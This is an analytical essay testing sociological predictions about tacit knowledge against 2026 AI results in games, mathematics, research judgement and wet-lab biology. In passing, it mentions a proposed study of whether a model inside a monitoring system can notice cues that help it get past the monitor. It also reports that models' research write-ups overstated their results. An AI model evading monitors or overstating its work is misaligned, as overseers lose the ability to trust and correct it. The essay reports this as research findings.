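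Entrants to the foundation's public competition, who had to use models they could run offline, put much of their work into this problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, reusable code and hypotheses it has ruled out. Notes can easily omit ruled-out hypotheses, as scientific papers often omit failed attempts. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. According to Faisal, the winning entry in the competition for papers let a model use code to search its complete history.

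### Rules written as symbols

Astra did well partly by making the rules explicit. ARC Prize found that it wrote down how each game worked as a compact set of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. This would help with the most common failure of earlier models, which was to notice what an action did without working out a usable rule. For example, a model could notice that "ACTION3 rotates the object" but miss that the object's direction decides which side gets painted. A player who knows both can plan what to do before making a move.

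Two months earlier, people had to build this procedure into the harness. Zeng and colleagues designed a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and run it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.3% with the official harness. A combination of two Claude models reached 99%.

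Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. When a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The public games had also been online for months. Discussing a similar result in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) warns that a model newer than the games may do well on them without doing well on unseen ones. Astra's scores on the semi-private set are better evidence.

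This way of winning poses an unexpected problem for the theory of tacit knowledge. Ryle mocked the idea that a skilled person first consults a theory and then acts on it, but Astra seems to have played in roughly that way, and it used fewer actions than most people. Its success shows that a machine can work out and state the rules by itself, starting from coloured squares, but not that it can acquire know-how that nobody could state.

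Dreyfus would have found that surprising, because deciding what counts as an object, and which changes matter, is a form of the relevance problem. Programmers had made these decisions for the early programs that worked with simulated blocks, but no one made them for Astra. Still, the worlds of Astra's games were about as small as those of the early programs. ARC Prize itself points out that the same action in the same situation always has the same result in these games, and that each game has a definite end. Every game also has a complete list of rules, because somebody programmed it, whereas Dreyfus argued that no such list exists for a drawing room or a baseball match.

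The games count against Prediction 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings but left its weights the same, so it had learned nothing new from anyone's writing. Astra's improvement is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, in which case the hidden games were new examples of a familiar kind. But learning by practicing other games is different from learning what people have written about the hidden ones.

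### Three mathematical results

The answer to an open problem is unknown, so nobody can practise on it. Models also answered some open problems in 2026, and three of those answers show how varied the work was.

The first concerns a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*. Shrinking the grid can give more. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside the original grid has 12 others exactly five units away: four along its row and column, and eight that are three units away in one direction and four in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into one unit, which gives nearly 6*n* pairs.

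Larger grids allow distances that arise in even more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε greater than zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements of *n* points, with *n* arbitrarily large, that have at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Collins and Thorne argue that a model will be at a disadvantage with creative ideas, because such ideas at first go against the statistics of what people have written. Here the model rejected what had been the best-known statement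 about the problem for eighty years.

The second result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found by July with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such rule takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another rule of the same type undoes it by taking (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*).

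The Jacobian determinant of any such rule measures roughly how much the rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. In the example, it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some rule of the same type must undo the original. The counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers.

To check a counterexample of this kind, a reader calculates the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and then confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. There are far too many candidates to try them all, so something in the model, or in the way people worked with it, had to narrow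 the search to promising ones. When mathematicians do this, they usually call it intuition, and they can seldom say how it works.

The third result, VP ≠ VNP, differs from the others because it rules something out. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a person can turn most of the entries into zeros and calculate it in roughly *n*³ steps for a table with *n* rows. This shortcut fails for the permanent because the same operation changes its value.

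Since the late 1970s, researchers had wanted to know whether the permanent has another shortcut. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it has none, meaning that over ordinary numbers, no fixed power of *n* bounds the number of additions and multiplications required. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In *VP ≠ VNP*, his colleague Lance Fortnow (2026) called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

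The proof has to exclude every possible method of calculation, including those no one has imagined, so a model could not have proved this by finding one object by luck, as it might have with the Jacobian conjecture. The proof is also much harder for a person to check, but both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step.

These results make the strongest form of Prediction 1 untenable. The answers were not in the written record, which in at least one case favoured the opposite answer. Collins and Thorne could fairly reply that the questions were in the record, since people had been writing about the Jacobian conjecture for decades, and that the models used methods of proof that people had developed. That defence preserves the wording of Prediction 1, but they would have to give up their broader claim that models seem cleverer only because people are. A human mathematician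 who settles a famous problem also gets the question and most of the methods from other people, and people still credit the mathematician with some of the intelligence.

### Hypernormal science

Collins could also reply that mathematics and games resemble hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on procedures that they advance by solving predefined puzzles. He and several co-authors had set out the idea before any of these results. Collins and Thorne add that such work is limited only by time and resources, "not by the need for creativity or the need to persuade others".

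The main example in *Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) is the experience of co-author Jeff Shrager, who had trained in computer science and psychology. He studied molecular biology from textbooks on the train to work, then volunteered in a laboratory. About a year after starting full time, he had learned enough to help identify a gene that protects certain bacteria from damage in strong light. He took many of his procedures straight from a manual that he compares to *The Joy of Cooking*. Critics questioned his decision to switch the lights on and off abruptly, when dawn and dusk are gradual, but none doubted that he had handled the bacteria and genes correctly, even though he was nearly a beginner.

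Physicists trying to detect gravitational waves had no manual. After a long apprenticeship, they joined a field where researchers still disagreed about which kind of detector could work and what counted as a detection.

To place a field between these extremes, Collins and colleagues list the agreements it reaches as it matures:

1. Its members agree on the basic concepts.
2. They agree on the principles of the experiments that bear on those concepts.
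3. They agree on which experiments and equipment work best.
4. They share a language in which specialists with different skills can coordinate their work.
5. They share the practical skills too, so that anyone can take over anyone else's task with little preparation.

Ordinary science stops at the fourth stage, but a hypernormal field reaches the fifth. After that, researchers can hand routine work to companies, then to people with little training, and perhaps eventually to machines.

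This boundary is usable because a sociologist could place a field on the list before anyone knew how models would perform in it. Research mathematics falls short of the fifth stage, because a number theorist cannot take over a complexity theorist's work with little preparation, and in many specialities only a handful of people can follow a new proof. Mathematics is therefore not hypernormal by the 2023 criteria, and a model's success at VP ≠ VNP falls outside the boundary.

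Mathematics does have one feature of a hypernormal science to an extreme degree, which is that mathematicians almost always come to agree on whether a finished proof is correct. The list treats growing agreement and interchangeable skills as parts of a single process, but mathematicians agree about results despite having very different skills. They also disagree about which problems and methods are promising.

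Collins and Thorne, however, use the result to classify the field, rather than using the criteria to predict the result. They write that if computers contribute new knowledge in some field, the field "must be close to being hypernormal". By this reasoning, no success could count against their prediction. Their claim about creativity has the same problem. If every problem a computer solves is then judged to have been limited only by time and resources, calling a problem hypernormal adds no information beyond the fact that a computer solved it.

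The 2023 paper deserves some credit for caution. It names chess, Go and mathematical problems as successes from which people wrongly infer general intelligence, and it locates the real difficulty in "cultural understanding in unanticipated circumstances". ARC-AGI-3 provides unanticipated circumstances without any culture, so by this standard, published three years earlier, Astra's score has no bearing on the paper's main claim. But the paper also expected growing computer power to create "more and more opportunities for hypernormality", and it did not say where this would stop. Without a fixed limit, its argument can't be used to predict what next year's computers will be unable to do.

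### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A simpler boundary, between verifiable and open-ended tasks, fits the results of 2026 better. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Anyone can determine whether a task is verifiable before a model attempts it, whereas Collins and Thorne's "must" can't be applied in advance.

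This boundary also has an explanation that requires no theory of human society. Verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning, and a model can check and correct its own work on them as it goes. Zeng and colleagues' harness relied on such checking, since each move in a game tested the model's program of the rules. The explanation assumes that skill carries over from solved problems to unsolved ones, because developers have no answer to an open problem to train on. The mathematical results show that it can carry over a long way.

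Collins's criteria and the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks often lead to the same forecast, but not always. Copy-editors at one publisher can take over each other's work with little preparation, so their field is hypernormal in the 2023 sense, or close to it, and Collins's criteria imply that models should do well there. But no program can certify that an edited chapter reads well, so the verifiability distinction implies that models should do less well there than in mathematics. In research mathematics, a machine can check the answers but few people share the skills, and the verifiability distinction has given the better forecast.

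"Verifiable" can also become a label for whatever models succeed at, if people apply it carelessly. Most real work includes both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. In all three mathematical results, people had chosen the question and stated it exactly, in one case eighty years earlier. A computer can check a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but not whether the question was worth decades of effort or whether the definitions behind it were the right ones. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's summary of the year was that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. To apply the distinction properly, a forecaster has to specify which part of the work the model will do and who or what will assess it.

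ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Its designers will have to decide how to score these ideas. If they use a program, invention will become another verifiable task that developers can train models to do. If they ask people to judge, the scores will depend on how much experts agree on which ideas are good.

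## Judging research as experts do

Prediction 5 is that models misjudge what an expert community would take seriously. It comes from Collins's survey, years before ChatGPT existed, of a small group of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

### A paper nobody wanted to read

Collins sent the physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that their detectors could not work. The detectors were interferometers, which split a laser beam, send the halves along two long tubes and compare them when they return. The paper was a radical critique of the orthodox design, in which the air is pumped out of the tubes. One of the physicists said that the figures were clear and the equations mostly explained, and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

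Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this decision. Five concern the paper's author and journal. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, had never come across this article or a similar one by him, and could see that he had achieved little in science. They also noticed that the journal's authors kept citing one another. The sixth reason was the argument, which they took for a typical attack on relativity, a genre long past its "sell-by date". The seventh was something about the style that they could not spell out. Collins himself added the eighth, that their training had already directed their attention elsewhere. While working towards a doctorate, physicists absorb the assumptions of their speciality, such as the need for a vacuum in the tubes, and learn which journals they can ignore.

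Nobody had looked for a mistake in the paper, so none of the eight reasons is that it contained one. Not looking was sensible, since hardly anyone cites most of what scientists publish. The physicists knew they might be overlooking an unknown Einstein. In this case they lost nothing, because interferometers with evacuated tubes detected gravitational waves in 2015.

Collins and Thorne argue that a language model could not learn to make such decisions in the way physicists do. The criteria are almost entirely tacit, and people acquire them by talking with colleagues during an apprenticeship in a small, closed, trusting group. Almost nothing has been written about either a promising new idea or a worthless one, so a model that judged ideas by how much had been written about them would reject both. Physicists sometimes investigate a wild idea, as they did when Joseph Weber claimed that detectors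 made from metal bars were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

The list of reasons supports this argument less than Collins and Thorne suggest. A program with access to a citation database could check most of the paper's pedigree. Collins and Thorne object that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, but a network can learn a threshold from examples without anyone stating it. Physicists have also written a lot about people who reject relativity. They accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. That leaves the feel for style and the occasional exception, such as Weber, though Weber got a hearing partly because of a reputation that anyone could look up.

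Collins's own experience also complicates the argument, because it suggests that taking part in a speciality's conversations is not enough to make its experts' judgements. He could pass for one of these physicists in conversation, but he says he still lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that their judgements required.

Collins and Thorne asked their panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no. Scientists have published that verdict many times, so the answers show only that models can recognise a fringe claim after experts have rejected it in print. Contrary to some web summaries of their work, Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any model.

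### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

A better test would use unpublished work and remove clues about pedigree. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton reported such a test in *TASTE*. They asked whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals, so there was no author or journal to go by. One proposal was to study whether a model working inside a monitoring system can notice things, such as delays, that would help it get past the monitor.

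Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest judgements, those in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored one at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs. They estimated how well people would do by comparing each label with the scores of researchers who had not been in that discussion, and found 77% agreement. A more common measure, which compares only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gave 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the pairs.

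The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of about ten points either way, so it was only just better than chance. The other models scored between about 41% and chance or slightly above it, and none of their scores differed reliably from guessing. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

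Claude had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the instructions told the judges not to dwell on how well it answered that question. Some errors arose because the models did so anyway. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, not far below the human estimate. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

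A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Ten minutes is probably longer than most of Collins's physicists spent on the fringe paper, so the test resembles the quick sorting he had in mind. It is weaker evidence about the considered opinion a researcher would form before spending four months on a project.

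### Doing the research

Researchers need judgement to carry out projects as well as to assess proposals. They have to decide what to try, when to give up and which results matter, and several studies in 2026 tested models on these decisions.

In February, a researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to automate his job and found that AI failed at all his tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger project that followed, in which the group graded models on its employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

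A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

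That last preference is the most relevant to Prediction 5. A model that produces a weak plan could improve by comparing several if it can recognise a better one, but it gains nothing from the comparison if it prefers its own weaker plan. However, Epoch's employees graded the work by their own office's standards, some of which a new human recruit would also have to learn.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are few, and people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept another approach. The split between engineering and research is still informative, because an agent can test whether a program works by running it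 but has no similar test for whether a result is worth reporting.

In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), a test with a measurable outcome. Models had to invent a method for training AI that matched a recent human invention they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task.

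These results all favour Prediction 5 to some degree, but one study from the same month counts against it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments once somebody else has chosen the problem. Each model proposed experiments for eight unpublished tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments and reported the results, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

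Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks, at least two for each, and took the best attempt on each task as the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the human standard. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

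Interpreting one experiment and choosing the next is central to a researcher's skill, and before these results many people would have called it tacit. But Sherburn left out the choice of problem, which is the part closest to Collins's example. The models also received a score after each experiment, whereas the physicists had no such feedback when judging whether the fringe paper was worth their time.

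### Learning experts' rules from their behaviour

Even if experts learn their standards in conversation and never state them, a model might be able to infer them from what the experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutors. An earlier team had collected online tutoring conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, and had asked experienced teachers how they would have replied. The team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step procedure.

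Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each group different guidance, and had each person reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices remained behind the experts on average.

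| Guidance the novices received | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Rules GPT-4o drew from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The procedure based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Rules GPT-4o drew from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices given the rules in the last row did about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices given the experts' own account of what they do. Polanyi would have expected that account to be incomplete, since the experts knew more than they could tell. But some of what they left out was put into words by a machine that had never taught in a classroom.

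GPT-4o's rules were fairly shallow. Their advantage over the interview-based procedure came from more caring replies, with no significant difference in usefulness. One rule was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of that group's replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The scores also came from a language model, GPT-4o, but when eight experienced tutors rated a sample, their ranking broadly agreed with the model's (a correlation of 0.71), so the scores are probably not arbitrary.

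Another comparison suggests that some of these rules had already been written down. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies itself, using either the rules it had extracted or general advice for tutors from two college websites. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but the extracted rules produced more useful replies, so GPT-4o had learned something specific about correcting mistakes in mathematics.

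This worked even though GPT-4o did not belong to a group of tutors, which counts against the view that only members can learn a group's unstated standards. Research judgement may be harder to extract. Baig and colleagues tried something similar, showing models examples of the safety researchers' preferences before testing them on new proposals. Together with the scoring instructions, the examples raised the score of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 59% to 66%, but lowered that of Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that the gains were unreliable because models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, instead of working out what made a proposal good.

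An expert tutor's reply shows much of what the tutor was trying to do. Scores of 4 for one proposal and 2 for another show very little about the reviewer's reasoning, and a decision not to read a paper usually leaves no record.

### Why models fall short

The poor results have at least three possible explanations. Experts may disagree so much that nobody could predict their opinions well. Models may lack access to the conversations in which experts form those opinions. Or developers may have no way to train a model on judgements that a machine cannot check. More than one could be true, but they imply different results.

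Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a model sort the causes of their disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In another 17%, someone had misread the proposal. These disagreements matter because Prediction 5 fails if models agree with experts as closely as experts agree with one another. On the original, unfiltered scores, agreement between experts was 53%, and a model could reach that level by guessing.

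On the 92 clearest pairs, disagreement explains much less. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If that equals 0.77, *q* is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *m* matches a label with probability *mq* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*). For Fable 5, which matched 60%, *m* is about 0.64, so allowing for the experts' errors raises its score by only four points.

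The calculation assumes that one proposal is better, but two researchers who value novelty differently might both be right. If disagreement between experts is the main explanation, then on a larger set of new pairs, models should disagree with each expert about as much as the experts disagree with one another, and the gap on the clearest pairs should disappear.

Collins and Thorne favour access to conversation as the explanation. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti make this more concrete by pointing out that scientists almost never publish what did not work, so knowledge of dead ends passes between colleagues over lunch or a beer, and some of it is lost when a technician retires. They suggest training one model only on what worked in some field and another on the failures as well, then comparing the two. If the second model did better, missing knowledge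 of failures would be part of the problem. But that knowledge would be relational tacit knowledge, which laboratories could supply by keeping better records, without models having to take part in the conversations.

The recordings from *TASTE* would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give one copy of a model transcripts of the discussions and another copy written comments of equal length by the same people, then ask both to predict how other researchers would judge new proposals. If only the transcripts helped, that would be good evidence for Collins and Thorne. If neither helped, Collins and Thorne could reply that a few hours of transcripts can't replace an apprenticeship, so they would have to say beforehand how much conversation should be enough.

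The researchers' own discussions did not bring them much closer to a common standard. Baig and colleagues compared each judgement with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. After the discussions, agreement rose from 59% to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Talking may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions were sound without making them agree more overall. However, an hour's discussion is a weak test of what years in a laboratory can do.

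More of the results fit the explanation that models lack training on judgements nobody can check. Models generally do worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, and *TASTE* and *TasteVal* show the same contrast within AI research. Although models had no access to AI researchers' private conversations in either study, one model beat the experts in *TasteVal*, where every experiment produced a score. In *TASTE*, most models could not reliably predict which proposal an expert would prefer. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and the models differed. Opus 5.5 beat the experts in *TasteVal*, but the version that scored near chance in *TASTE* was the older Opus 5.

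Epoch's training-method test is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since the models could measure how well each of their methods worked and still achieved little. One possible answer is that a researcher can learn from a score how good an idea is, but not where to look for a better one. If so, models will need practice at choosing ideas as well as improving them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's account, because the two newer models already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

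To test the training explanation, researchers could carry out several hundred small proposals and train a model to predict which would succeed, without showing it any expert's opinions or conversations. They could then test it on new pairs from *TASTE*. If it agreed with the experts more often than before, models had lacked a training signal. If it got better at predicting results but not the experts' preferences, those preferences must depend on something other than likely results. That might be a standard people absorb from their colleagues, as Collins believes, or a prejudice the colleagues share.

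## Laboratory skill on paper and at the bench

Prediction 6 is that text does not convey bodily skill. Laboratory work is a good test of this because scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat their experiments, yet sociologists have long reported that the published methods are not enough. In the best-known case, the TEA laser, nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. Outsiders can also measure the physical results of laboratory work, so a test doesn't need an expert to judge whether a learner has acquired the skill.

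Jeff Shrager's success with a laboratory manual suggests that biology should be one of the easier sciences to learn from text, but he worked among experienced people. A beginner with a language model can read the manual and ask questions about it, but has no experienced person to watch.

### Troubleshooting in writing

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions, written and reviewed by specialists, about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

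Many scientists use "tacit knowledge" to mean practical know-how of this kind. But o3 had never worked in a laboratory, so it must have learned the answers from the written record or inferred them from it. Such knowledge is at most relational, because people can write it down. By 2025 they had evidently written down enough of it for a model to do well.

A model that outscores specialists can still give unreliable advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same test for a newer model, says experts got only 21.1% of the questions without pictures right. A model could score twice as high and be wrong more often than right. A beginner would probably miss bad answers that an expert might spot.

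A written question also leaves less for the reader to work out, because the person who wrote it has already noticed that something is wrong and decided which facts to mention. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test built on raw experimental data, on the grounds that charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

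Agents do less well when nobody points out what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. For each one, an agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. The researchers graded its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%, while three other agents met between 18% and 30%.

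The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed, just as models that fail the car wash question know that a car must be present to be washed. The scores may somewhat understate the agents' ability, because another competent laboratory might have decided differently, and Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily. None of the tasks required hands, so models find laboratory work hard partly because they have trouble using what they know, which better robots would not fix.

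### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each:

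1. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models.
2. An independent statistician divided them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.
3. Each person worked alone on five tasks. The staff explained the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.
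4. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from measured whether it met a fixed standard.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) achieved this. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

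The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A very large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

People with models tended to do better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and 21 of these had a higher completion rate in the group with models.

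Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than their registered outcome.

Forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

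| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, and not only those about the models. They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed with just the internet. Collins's idea of mismatched saliences would explain this, since people who have long had a skill may no longer notice how much they had to learn. But only 17 virologists took part, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

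### Wrong advice and untrained hands

The later study *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) uses the participants' notebooks and conversations to examine one core task that requires a good deal of planning before any work at the bench. It suggests that the beginners struggled only partly because they lacked the manual skill to use knowledge the models had supplied.

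In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for this task requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed it. Many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, and by their last attempt only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Poor manual skill therefore explains less of the low completion rate than it first seemed to. Mid-2025 models had often given people incorrect advice, although the planning could have been done entirely on a computer.

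Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it leaves 35 people failing with a workable plan. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since bad advice stopped about half of the group before manual skill could matter, and most of the rest failed anyway.

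The trial is also only an indirect test of Prediction 6, because everyone in it practised for weeks and could watch videos. The comparison measures how much a model adds to practice and the internet, not how far someone could get with text alone.

Participants' opinions somewhat support the prediction. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey careful handling, or the look of healthy cells, better than written answers do. Recognizing healthy cells is close to Polanyi's example of recognizing a familiar face.

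But more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells with no teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard because laboratories traditionally pass the skill from person to person. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people concerned with biosecurity overestimate such obstacles. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

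This is compatible with Prediction 6. A skill that can't be learned from a description may still take only a few weeks of practice to learn. Collins's theory explains why text is not enough but not how long practice takes, and for many practical purposes the time matters most.

The results of the written tests and the trial can be reconciled if "tacit" bench knowledge is a mixture of different kinds. Much of it was relational, such as what usually causes a known fault, and has since been written down. A model can pass this on, provided its advice is correct. Steady hands and a sense of timing still come from practice. Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder to classify. Jia and colleagues point out that the remedies for common failures are well documented, but a beginner has to notice a failure before looking up its remedy.

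### Knowing what to ask

Hong and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the models could have helped more if the beginners had known what to ask. Someone without a background in biology may not recognise an incomplete answer or think of the right follow-up question. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

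People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence for or against the explanation, because people who ask more questions don't necessarily ask better ones. A comparison with written tasks is more informative. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with another randomised study published the same month, in which models substantially helped beginners answer written questions about biology. Somebody else had already formulated those problems, so the beginners only had to pass them on to the model.

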